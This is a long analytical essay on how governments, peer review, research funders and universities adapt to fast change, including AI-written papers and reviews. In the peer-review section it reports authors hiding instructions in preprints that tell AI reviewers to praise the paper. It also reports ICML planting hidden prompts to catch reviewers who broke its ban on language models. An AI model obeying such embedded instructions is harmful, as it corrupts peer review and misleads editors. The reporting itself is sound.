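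A political order can also weaken quickly while its constitution stays the same. Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's expert rating of Congress's power to restrain the American president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than 100 years. The ratings for elections remained stable. Nord and colleagues judge the speed of the overall decline to be unprecedented in modern history. V-Dem recalculates its scores every year and may revise the size of the fall. But if the ratings are roughly right, an executive can remove limits on its own power much faster than reformers usually create them.

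### Passing a rule and being able to apply it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, 29 months after Roosevelt's inauguration. The government then had to set up a new agency and give tens of millions of workers a number and an earnings record. It paid the first monthly pension in January 1940, so the reform took almost seven years from the inauguration if the time needed to carry it out is included.

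The two steps are especially easy to tell apart in the transitions from communism, because so many countries changed their rules at about the same time. Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990. It could do this in a day because officials mainly had to stop setting them. A stock exchange needed brokers, a regulator and companies with believable accounts, and Warsaw's did not open until April 1991. Poland's mass privatisation programme began in 1995.

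East Germany acquired an entire legal system when it joined West Germany in October 1990, less than a year after the Berlin Wall fell. West Germany also sent thousands of officials and judges to apply it, and paid much of the cost. No other post-communist country could get outside help on that scale. Russia adopted a new constitution in 1993, but its government collected too little tax to pay wages and pensions on time, and it defaulted on its domestic debt in 1998.

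The countries that joined the European Union had a detailed model and a strong reason to follow it. Applicants had to adopt tens of thousands of pages of EU law and build the courts and agencies to enforce it. Eight post-communist countries joined in 2004, about fifteen years after the old regimes fell. Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, and the EU kept a special watch on their courts and anti-corruption efforts until 2023.

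Democracy spread unevenly in Eastern Europe after the Cold War. Using V-Dem's scores, Nord and colleagues report that the region's average level of democracy, with every country counted equally, rose dramatically and then levelled off around 2000. Weighted by population, the average has been declining since the mid-1990s and is now back at about its 1990 level. The two measures differ because small countries became more democratic while Russia, the most populous, became an autocracy again.

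Capacity can lag behind a constitution for even longer. Mexico's 1917 constitution was one of the most progressive of its time. According to Elkins and colleagues, it did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s and did not bring real political competition until the 1990s.

Some of the fastest government responses were possible because the systems they needed already existed. After Congress passed its rescue law in March 2020, the federal tax office sent payments to millions of households within about three weeks because it already had their bank details. The same law increased unemployment benefits, which the states pay through their own computer systems. Some of those systems were too old to calculate a different top-up for each worker, so Congress gave everyone the same extra $600 a week, and many people still waited a long time for their money. A government preparing for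 a decade of fast change might therefore gain more from updating its payment systems than from passing a law in advance, since it could pass the law in two weeks when needed.

### A technology that keeps changing

In most of these cases, the technology changed little while people were trying to govern it. Japan's government built its first railway in 1872 by copying trains that had run in Britain for decades. A law against twelve-hour shifts for children still made sense after the mills bought better looms.

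Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception. Within twelve years of Hiroshima, countries had tested hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, while talks on controlling the first bombs had failed. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty could still work because all the new weapons needed plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors could account for the same materials however bomb designs changed.

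Governments that had joined the ozone treaty could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list, without each having to ratify the change. They did so several times as the science became clearer. Adding a new chemical to the list still required the slower process of ratification.

Providing for a new technology is harder in a constitution. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, which were urgent then. Elkins and colleagues suggest that a rigid constitution may suit a society where technology changes slowly but perform poorly where it changes fast. They didn't test that idea directly. None of the countries in their data has had a century of technical progress in ten years, so their estimate of how much flexibility helps may be too high or too low for such a decade.

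The first governments to adjust their political orders to transformative AI might lack a model to copy more than any other resource, because no country has done it yet. Japan's leaders, by contrast, could sail to America and Europe in 1871 and see working parliaments, armies and schools, and Poland's could read the EU's rulebook.

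## Peer review and research funding when machines write papers

Journals and research funders also had no precedent to follow when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their procedures depend on writing being slow. When a paper or grant application took weeks to write, authors submitted roughly as many as a limited number of volunteer reviewers could read. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can draft either in minutes, but the reviewers still read at the same speed.

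A paper is written, submitted, reviewed, and then accepted or rejected, and publication counts towards its author's next job or grant. Grant applications go through much the same stages, but the successful ones receive funding. AI has made some of these stages much less work and hardly changed others.

### Writing papers and applications

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and a model's rewrites of them. They counted an author as an adopter of language models from the first abstract the detector flagged, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists.

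People writing in a second language seem to have gained the most. The increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the server, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

Some of this increase may have happened without AI. A scientist with several papers to write up has more reason to try a language model, and more abstracts for the detector to flag. But the data end before models that reason at length arrived, so the figures may be too low for today's tools.

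Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will judge them by the author's name and university instead, which would take away much of what second-language writers had gained.

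Research can cover a narrower range of topics even as scientists publish more papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI methods among tens of millions in the natural sciences. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, scientists who used AI produced about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and the scientists who followed it up engaged with one another 22% less.

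Selection explains part of the individual gains, since ambitious scientists with good data are more likely to take up AI. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning to analyse data, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots that write. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters of language models cited younger and slightly less prominent work, and more books. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may help a scientist find an obscure book while everyone keeps working on the same few problems, where the best data sets are. Hao and colleagues propose building AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

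There is less evidence on funding, but it points the same way. Dashun Wang's group at Northwestern University examined grant applications from two American universities and public records of federal grants. In 2026 it reported that applications with more AI-written text were more similar to recently funded projects. At the National Institutes of Health, these applications were also more likely to be funded, and those that were funded led to more papers, but not to a larger number of highly cited ones. The group found no such advantage at the National Science Foundation.

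The European Union's main postdoctoral fellowship scheme received 17,058 applications in 2025, 65% more than the year before, and could fund fewer than one in ten. AI probably made applying easier, but American scientists were also looking for work abroad that year, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the increase.

### The load on a reviewer

The average number of reviews that each reviewer has to write is

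load = submissions × reviews per paper / reviewers.

Suppose a conference has 16,000 reviewers and receives 20,000 papers, each of which needs four reviews. Each reviewer has to review five papers on average. If the number of papers doubles and the organisers recruit 20% more reviewers, that rises to about 8.3. A reviewer with 20 hours available could then spend only 2.4 hours on each paper, down from four. To return to five papers per reviewer, the organisers would have to find another 12,800 reviewers or reduce the number of reviews per paper to an average of 2.4.

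Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 7,243 for 2024 to about 11,600 for 2025 and 19,490 for 2026. NeurIPS, another such conference, received 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of the growth comes from the boom in AI research, so machine-written papers do not explain all of it.

So far the conferences have found enough reviewers, partly by requiring authors to review. ICLR collected about 28,000 reviews in 2024 and 75,800 for 2026, which is 3.9 per paper in both years. Requiring authors to review works when the extra papers come from new authors, because they add to the pool of reviewers, but not when the same authors write more, which is what Kusumegi and colleagues measured. If every author in the example wrote 36% to 60% more papers and the pool of reviewers stayed the same, the load would rise from 5 to between 6.8 and 8.

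Drafting authors into reviewing also lowers the average expertise. A paper may go to a student who has never worked on its subject.

### Reviews written by machines

Overloaded reviewers can use a chatbot to write their reviews. In 2024 a group led by Weixin Liang at Stanford estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four recent AI conferences. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, later screened all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 21% as fully machine-written and found signs of AI use in more than half.

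The first figure is a share of text and the second a share of reviews, so they don't show a clear trend. Pangram also profits from alarm about the problem. Still, its detector flagged almost no reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, so false positives probably explain little of the 21%.

Some authors have tried to exploit the use of AI in peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with instructions for any AI reading the paper to praise it, hidden from human reviewers in white or tiny type.

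Writing a review now takes little effort, but it is still hard to find people who have understood the paper and will stand by their opinion of it. Conferences had trouble finding enough of them even before AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been run again.

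When decisions are this noisy, anyone who can produce applications with little effort gains by submitting more of them. If a weak grant application has a 10% chance of success and each decision is independent, someone who submits six has a 47% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶), and someone who submits forty has a chance of over 98%.

### How quickly the rules changed

The NIH reported in July 2025 that one investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. It announced a limit of six per investigator per year, which took effect ten weeks later. The table measures each delay from ChatGPT's release, which exaggerates the delay for the later rules because the surges in submissions they address took time to build up.

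| Rule | In force | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, a machine-learning conference, bans papers containing AI-generated text | January 2023 | 5 weeks |
| The NIH forbids reviewers to use generative AI on applications | June 2023 | 7 months |
| The NIH limits each investigator to six applications a year | September 2025 | 34 months |
| arXiv's computer science section refuses review articles and position papers that have not passed peer review elsewhere | October 2025 | 35 months |
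| arXiv stops accepting a university email address as sufficient vetting for new authors | January 2026 | 38 months |
| ICML rejects papers by reviewers who broke its AI rule | March 2026 | 40 months |

These times are short compared with the 80 years that refereeing took to spread from one British journal to another. In each case a single body owned the rule and could change it alone. arXiv hardly had to change its rule. It had never formally accepted review articles in computer science, but its moderators let good ones through while there were few. They stopped doing so once hundreds were arriving every month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

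ICML's experience in 2026 is the most instructive because the organisers tested whether reviewers obeyed the rules. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into its review, then searched the reviews for those phrases. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban and rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Journals' disclosure policies had neither a test nor a penalty, and almost no author in He and Bu's sample obeyed them. But ICML's method only catches reviewers who give a model the whole file and don't read its output, and reviewers will know about the method next year.

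The NIH's cap of six applications a year stops extreme cases but does little to reduce the ordinary load, because few investigators exceeded six anyway, according to the agency. Applications to the European fellowship scheme rose by 65% even though it already limited each researcher to one per call.

### The 722 manuscripts

Machine-written papers ought to be easiest to handle in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Lean is a programming language for doing this. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows.

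In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from the company's models. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by one unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

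Some of the claims would be among the most important in their fields if they held up. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science alone, including a method of multiplying matrices much faster than any known before. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had produced another result, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would win an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

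Less than a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on it. The company revised another 14, repairing proofs and correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but a later Infobae article credits outside experts with finding them (*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

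According to that second article, from late November, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, a computer has checked roughly 156 main results and nobody has fully checked the other 216. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, since without them nobody can tell how much to trust its next answer.

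Reading the manuscripts has been slow and often unpleasant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked through 30 in his own area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems, and would have thrown it out as a journal editor. But Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, and Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he read cited other people's work better than before.

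If a competent referee needed 40 hours per manuscript, a modest estimate for research mathematics, reading all 722 once would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. A field might well find those hours for one release, but it could not do so every month.

Lean reduces this work but leaves some of it to people, as two cases since the release have shown. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

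In the other case, the dispute was over what had been proved. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, and gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it. When they released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem was a weak form of existence that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. Woit is a fierce critic of the company, but anyone can check this objection against the published statement. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but someone who knows the subject must judge whether it is the theorem people wanted.

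The committee released the full manuscript after about a month, following complaints about secrecy. Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check that the formal statements match the claims stated in words, and that the assessments of the parts beyond pure Yang–Mills theory are very incomplete.

Under pressure from mathematicians, OpenAI helped set up an independent advisory group of leading mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September, three weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the group published its recommendations. It asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind each result, to supply formal proofs where possible, and to pay for the work of understanding the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI followed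 some of this advice but withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from such a model. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company.

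Even so, checking proofs is quickly becoming easier. The Navier–Stokes proof took AI agents about 88 hours to find and 17 more to put into Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. If that becomes typical, mathematicians will soon be able to establish easily that a proof is correct, but they will be short of understanding.

### Two research questions and two rejections

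Most research has nothing like Lean. An experiment can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Kirgis and colleagues designed a test of whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can avoid this mistake.

They got the central research questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026, from the papers' authors. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The papers were not public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

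The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

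The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Both papers also ran past the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

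The agents could ask for AI reviews of their drafts, and the reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. They lacked the judgement to see that a project had failed and start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures on one of the questions, so the first agent's software was probably not to blame. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result could soon be out of date. The test also does not show how much research needs this kind of judgement. An agent that does all the engineering could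 still greatly speed up the work of a scientist who supplies the questions.

Rejecting these papers so confidently took a lot of expertise, which is worrying for peer review. The graders had spent months on the same questions, while an ordinary reviewer has a few hours. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. In 2025, reviewers for an ICLR workshop scored one of three entirely machine-written papers above the bar for acceptance.

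### Limits and tools, or new rules for credit

Some scientists think that caps, penalties and better software will be enough. The rules in the table require few resources, and the conferences that adopted them are still running. AI can also help reviewers. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, some reviewers received private AI feedback on their drafts, such as a request to make a vague criticism specific. Of these reviewers, 27% revised their reviews, and readers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial couldn't establish whether the committee accepted better papers as a result.

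Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that would check a paper's methods and claims. Their co-author Mathijs de Vaan said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step is to find out whether language models can pick out the more rigorous papers. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their tool did this, because both papers it judged were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

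The argument for rebuilding starts from this shortage of expert judgement. Universities and funders reward people for writing papers, but hardly at all for checking other people's. That made some sense when papers took a lot of work to write, because a long list of them was evidence of sustained effort, but it makes much less sense when a language model can lengthen the list by half. On this view, a scientist who finds the flaw in a widely used result, or turns an AI's proof into something students can learn from, should be hired for that work.

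Some institutions have already changed their rules to deal with large numbers of papers. In 2010, Germany's main research funder began letting applicants list no more than five papers, so that panels would read them instead of counting them. In 2026, the IJCAI conference introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had submitted others. The fee won't deter a well-funded laboratory, but the money supports reviewing, so authors help pay for the work they create for others.

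Funders could also read fewer applications by making larger awards. In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme that would give independent research teams $10 million to $50 million a year. If one $20 million team replaces 40 projects of $500,000 each, and one application in ten succeeds, the funder avoids reading 400 applications and has time to examine the few that remain carefully. But it also risks far more money on each choice, and nobody would know for years whether such teams do better work.

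Caps and tools look adequate to handle the number of papers, at least for the next few years and at venues willing to enforce them. But they don't change the role of papers in hiring. A young scientist whose rivals each publish 50% more still has to keep up, however well a conference polices its reviewers, and departments still have to choose between candidates. Changing what counts towards a job would require hundreds of departments and funders to act at roughly the same time, and so far very few have started.

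## Whether universities can change in time

Most of the departments that would have to change how they hire are in universities, which do research but also teach, certify what their students have learned and train new researchers. In 1963 Clark Kerr, who ran the University of California, called this combination a "multiversity". AI affects each part differently, so a university could transform its research within a few years while its degrees became steadily less informative to employers.

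### Four jobs in one institution

Students began using AI without waiting for a policy. *Universities are failing this AI moment*, by the University of Chicago biologist Blekhman (2026), cites a survey this year in which 95% of British undergraduates said they used it. An MIT committee's report on AI in teaching, learning and research training (MIT, 2026) draws on three campus surveys. In the student newspaper's survey in autumn 2025, 46% of undergraduate respondents used language models daily and another 30% several times a week. More than 80% used them to explain course material, and more than half to complete coursework.

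Instructors use AI too, but less than students. In the committee's own spring 2026 survey, 46% of students and 35% of instructors used ChatGPT often or very often. Instructors used AI mostly for administration and preparing classes, and much less for grading. Only 12% of the people invited replied, and keen users may have been more likely to answer.

In teaching, a chatbot's effect depends on how students use it. It can help a student who is stuck by explaining a proof, but it can also write the proof for a student who then learns nothing. In the newspaper's survey, 90% of undergraduates were at least somewhat concerned about relying on language models too much. The survey didn't measure how much they had learned, which would require testing them without a chatbot.

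Certification is more exposed. According to the committee, AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum. Suppose 60 of 100 students have mastered a course, and that 95% of them pass on take-home work, as do 20% of the other 40. Then 65 students pass, of whom 57 (88%) have mastered the course. If AI raises the pass rate of those 40 to 90%, 93 students pass and only 61% of them have mastered it. An employer would then learn almost nothing from a pass, since 60% of the whole class has mastered the course.

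Supervised exams restore some of this information, but a timed exam can't show whether a student can work on a hard problem for weeks. Oral exams are another option, but examining 300 students for twenty minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time.

New researchers learn largely by apprenticeship. About 93% of MIT undergraduates take part in a programme that places them in research groups, but some instructors told a committee they were considering using AI agents instead of hiring undergraduates. The committee doesn't say how many had done so. A professor who did might get results sooner, but the field would have fewer trained people years later. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked the judgement to abandon a failed idea. Students usually develop that judgement while doing the routine work that a professor would give to an agent.

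AI is speeding up much research, which strains journals and grant panels. In AI research, though, universities have lost the lead. The literary scholar Robbins reports in her August 2026 essay *Universities would prefer not to* that companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models released in 2025. Ten New York universities spent two years and $340 million to assemble about 400 of the specialised chips that run such models. In 2024, xAI installed 100,000 of these chips in 122 days. Robbins points out that 400 chips are still enough to study a university's own archives, which she thinks universities should be doing.

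### Who decides

Masten (2024), an economist at the University of Michigan, describes American faculty as having an exceptional combination of job security and authority. They have tenure and a large say over the curriculum and over whom to appoint, promote or dismiss. A professor can replace an essay with an oral exam next term without asking many people, but changing a degree's requirements may need approval from a department, a school-wide committee and a faculty senate, any of which can send the proposal back.

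Accreditation slows large changes at colleges in the United States, but it rarely affects small experiments, such as a professor trying a new kind of assignment. Students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a recognised accrediting agency has approved. These agencies review each college in full about every seven to ten years, and colleges need their approval in advance for some large changes, such as offering a new level of degree.

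Many instructors told MIT's committee that getting even small changes to curriculum requirements approved was time-consuming and burdensome. According to Blekhman, larger changes usually go through a task force that writes a report, a second committee that carries out the recommendations, a trial in one unit, and a review a year later.

Local freedom also produces contradictions. The University of Chicago gave all its staff and students free access to the chatbot Claude, while its social science division banned AI, laptops and phones from its core courses. California State University renewed a $39 million contract to provide ChatGPT to nearly half a million students, though 40% of its faculty forbid or discourage AI in class. In the British survey, 37% of students agreed that their institution encouraged AI use and 36% disagreed.

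Blekhman calls this variation in rules incoherent, and it is for a student who has to follow five sets of them. But the variation can also be sensible. MIT's committee argues that a poetry seminar and a software course need different policies, and a bad university-wide rule would do more damage than a bad rule in one department.

The larger problem is that good local ideas don't spread by themselves. Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, complains that universities apply almost none of their own research methods to how they teach and organise themselves (Mulgan (2026), in *As history shows, universities must adapt to a changing world*). He finds many experiments at the margins of universities but few people testing them systematically. Hundreds of professors may each spend a summer redesigning the same introductory course without any of them learning whose version worked.

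Daniel Hemel and David Pozen point out in a 2026 paper that outside trustees and the managers they install, rather than faculty, hold ultimate authority at nearly every American university (the law professor Madison reproduces the abstract in *News*). At public universities, politicians appoint most of the trustees. A board willing to fight the professors could therefore change a university much faster than its committees would.

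### Nine centuries of adding things

Cutler and Glaeser (2026), in *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium*, see faculty autonomy as one reason universities have lasted. Universities began as teachers' guilds, and their faculty have remained remarkably independent. In their model, this independence attracts intellectuals, people who care about knowledge partly for its own sake, and gives them power. Some of these intellectuals act as entrepreneurs and, with help from philanthropists, have changed what universities do in ways that firms rarely manage. The same independence explains why professors so often quarrel with one another, their bosses and the law.

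A firm usually tries only as many new products as its managers will approve, while a university with a thousand professors can try hundreds of courses and research topics at once. But professors have much less power to close what their colleagues have opened. Harvard Magazine's *Is Harvard Complacent?* observes that Harvard's departments and programmes multiply every year and almost none ever disappears. If Cutler and Glaeser are right, universities should be quick to create courses on AI and slow to drop requirements that AI has made pointless.

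Their question starts from the universities that survived, which makes survival look more common than it was. Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2022) collected data on university closures as well as openings between 800 and 1800. Revolutionary France abolished all its universities in 1793. Madison also finds the analysis too centred on the United States. Even there, faculty have not always been powerful. *An Academic Question*, a paper on tenure, notes that tenure and faculty governance became prominent in American colleges only after research had become one of their main functions. Autonomy therefore can't explain how the older colleges survived before they had much of it.

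The research university took a long time to spread. The historian Levine (2024), in *Research & Teaching*, traces it to Berlin, where Wilhelm von Humboldt's new university of 1810 joined teaching to the advancement of knowledge. Nearly ten thousand Americans studied in Germany in the nineteenth century. One of them, Daniel Coit Gilman, became the first president of Johns Hopkins University in 1876 and combined German research training with an undergraduate college on the English model. This came 66 years after the Berlin university opened, and it required a new university. Stanford and Chicago followed within fifteen years. Oxford did not introduce the German-style doctorate until 1917.

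Universities expanded much faster when governments paid them to. In June 1944 Congress passed the GI Bill, which covered tuition and living costs for returning soldiers. By 1947 veterans made up about half of American college students, and some 2.2 million eventually went to college under the law. Colleges put up temporary buildings and hired more teachers, but the law changed the education they offered far less than it changed who enrolled. The veterans mostly attended ordinary lectures and earned ordinary degrees.

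Reformers have repeatedly tried to separate teaching from research. In the 1920s Abraham Flexner wanted Johns Hopkins to give up its undergraduates. When that plan collapsed, he founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It still supports eminent scholars, but few others could afford to copy it. Black Mountain College, which opened in North Carolina in 1933, put teaching first instead. It closed in 1957. When free online courses drew huge numbers of students in 2012, many commentators expected them to replace universities, but hundreds of universities adopted online teaching themselves.

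Germany came closest to separating research from teaching. From 1911 it set up research institutes whose scientists had no teaching duties and won a large share of the Nobel prizes of their time. But the universities kept doing research, and the institutes' successors now run doctoral programmes.

Levine suggests that universities still combine research and teaching because this lets Americans support an elite and educate everyone else in the same place. She doesn't think efficiency explains it, and cites a 1996 analysis of nearly sixty studies which found that being good at research had very little to do with being good at teaching. Her explanation is hard to test, but she also makes a more useful prediction that people will keep adding new arrangements to the old university instead of taking it apart.

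### The monasteries

Mulgan draws a warning for universities from Europe's monasteries, which were rich, respected centres of learning five hundred years ago and had largely collapsed within two centuries. He attributes this to their failure to grasp how printing, the Reformation and a new spirit of inquiry were changing knowledge. Their leaders responded by merging small houses and centralising control, which he compares to the advice universities now buy from consultants.

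In England the monasteries closed much faster. Parliament closed the smaller ones in 1536, and the last abbey surrendered in March 1540. About 800 closed in those four years. They may have lost support by failing to keep up with new learning, but Henry VIII also wanted their land and could take it. He spared Oxford and Cambridge, although an act of 1545 gave him power over their colleges too, and in 1546 he founded Trinity College, Cambridge.

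The monasteries are therefore better evidence about political power than about technology. Tsinghua University in China is a more recent case. It survived eight years of exile during the Japanese occupation with its academic values intact but, according to Kirby's *How Universities Die*, could not so easily survive the Communist conquest of 1949. Internal freedom helps a university adapt as long as whoever controls its money and legal status lets it continue.

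American universities face some of that pressure now. *How the American Research University Survives*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2026, warned that they would decline as federal support fell unless they changed radically. A provost told Robbins that the struggle to keep her university running was preventing her from making the changes she wanted.

### What MIT found in eight months

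MIT's leaders asked for their report in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. As with Ogburn's compensation laws, most of the delay came before work began. The committee of students, faculty and staff met weekly during the spring and describes its work as five intense months. The president, Sally Kornbluth, released the report on 25 August (Kornbluth (2026), in *AI and education*).

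This was fast by university standards. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) took eleven months to reach a draft. Another MIT group, on the use of scholarly work to train AI, began in April 2025 and shared its results sixteen months later (Chandrakasan and Waitz, *Working Group on Scholarly Content and Generative AI*, 2026). But if the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, it would have doubled roughly twice between the MIT committee's appointment and its report.

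Besides cheating, the committee found that fewer students were coming to office hours or joining online discussions, and people reported fewer study groups. Instructors disliked policing AI use, while students feared false accusations and resented teachers who used AI for slides or grading but banned students from using it. The committee attributes these changes to AI but gives no counts, and it acknowledges that campus life was still recovering from the pandemic.

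Its claim that students are confused about the rules also needs some qualification. In the campus-wide survey, which had about 8,200 respondents, 72% of undergraduates agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance on AI. In the newspaper's survey, 75% said faculty expectations were clear. Students were much less satisfied with their preparation for work. About 70% expected skill with AI to matter in their careers, but 25% thought MIT was preparing them to use it professionally.

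The committee wants instructors to start with what students should know and be able to do, then redesign every subject where AI has undermined the teaching or the assessment. It recommends oral exams, portfolios, larger projects and regular work in person. Each class should post a policy explaining why AI is required, allowed or forbidden. These policies would come from a common menu that departments can adapt. The committee advises against relying on AI detectors, which make mistakes and encourage students to disguise their text. It also opposes limiting the number of top grades, because more competition would make cheating more tempting. Harvard has decided to impose such a limit from autumn 2027, Higher Ed Dive reports.

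A committee report recommends that MIT appoint a permanent committee, an AI lead in each school and a team to help instructors rebuild their courses. It also recommends that the faculty review its approval procedures this autumn so that experiments can start sooner. Instructors received guidance on class policies the day the report came out. New degree requirements will take much longer, and the report sets no date for them.

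MIT can afford more of this than most universities. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thinks the emphasis on residential life also keeps MIT exclusive now that learning is easier to get elsewhere (Downes (2026), in *AI and Education*). The approach would be very hard to copy at India's Indira Gandhi National Open University, which has about 7 million students. One twenty-minute oral exam for each of them would take about 2.3 million hours.

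### Finished, surviving or stalling

In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published an essay arguing that Kerr's multiversity is finished and that its parts will separate. According to the essay, lectures, problem sets and written exams used to serve both teaching and certification because students couldn't easily fake the thinking they required. AI now lets students fake it, which makes the old conflict between research and teaching impossible to hide. The essay criticises a Yale committee for giving AI only a few sentences in its April report on public trust. It also calls it an evasion for universities to emphasise campus life while leaving the classroom unchanged.

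MIT's findings support the premise about written assignments but are not enough to establish the conclusion. Every earlier attempt at separation in Levine's history failed or ended up working alongside universities. All of those attempts came when take-home work still gave some measure of students' learning, so their record may be a poor guide this time. Confident predictions of collapse have a bad record too. Mulgan recalls that the management writer Peter Drucker said in 1997 that campuses would be relics within thirty years. The world now has more than 260 million students, up from about 13 million in 1960.

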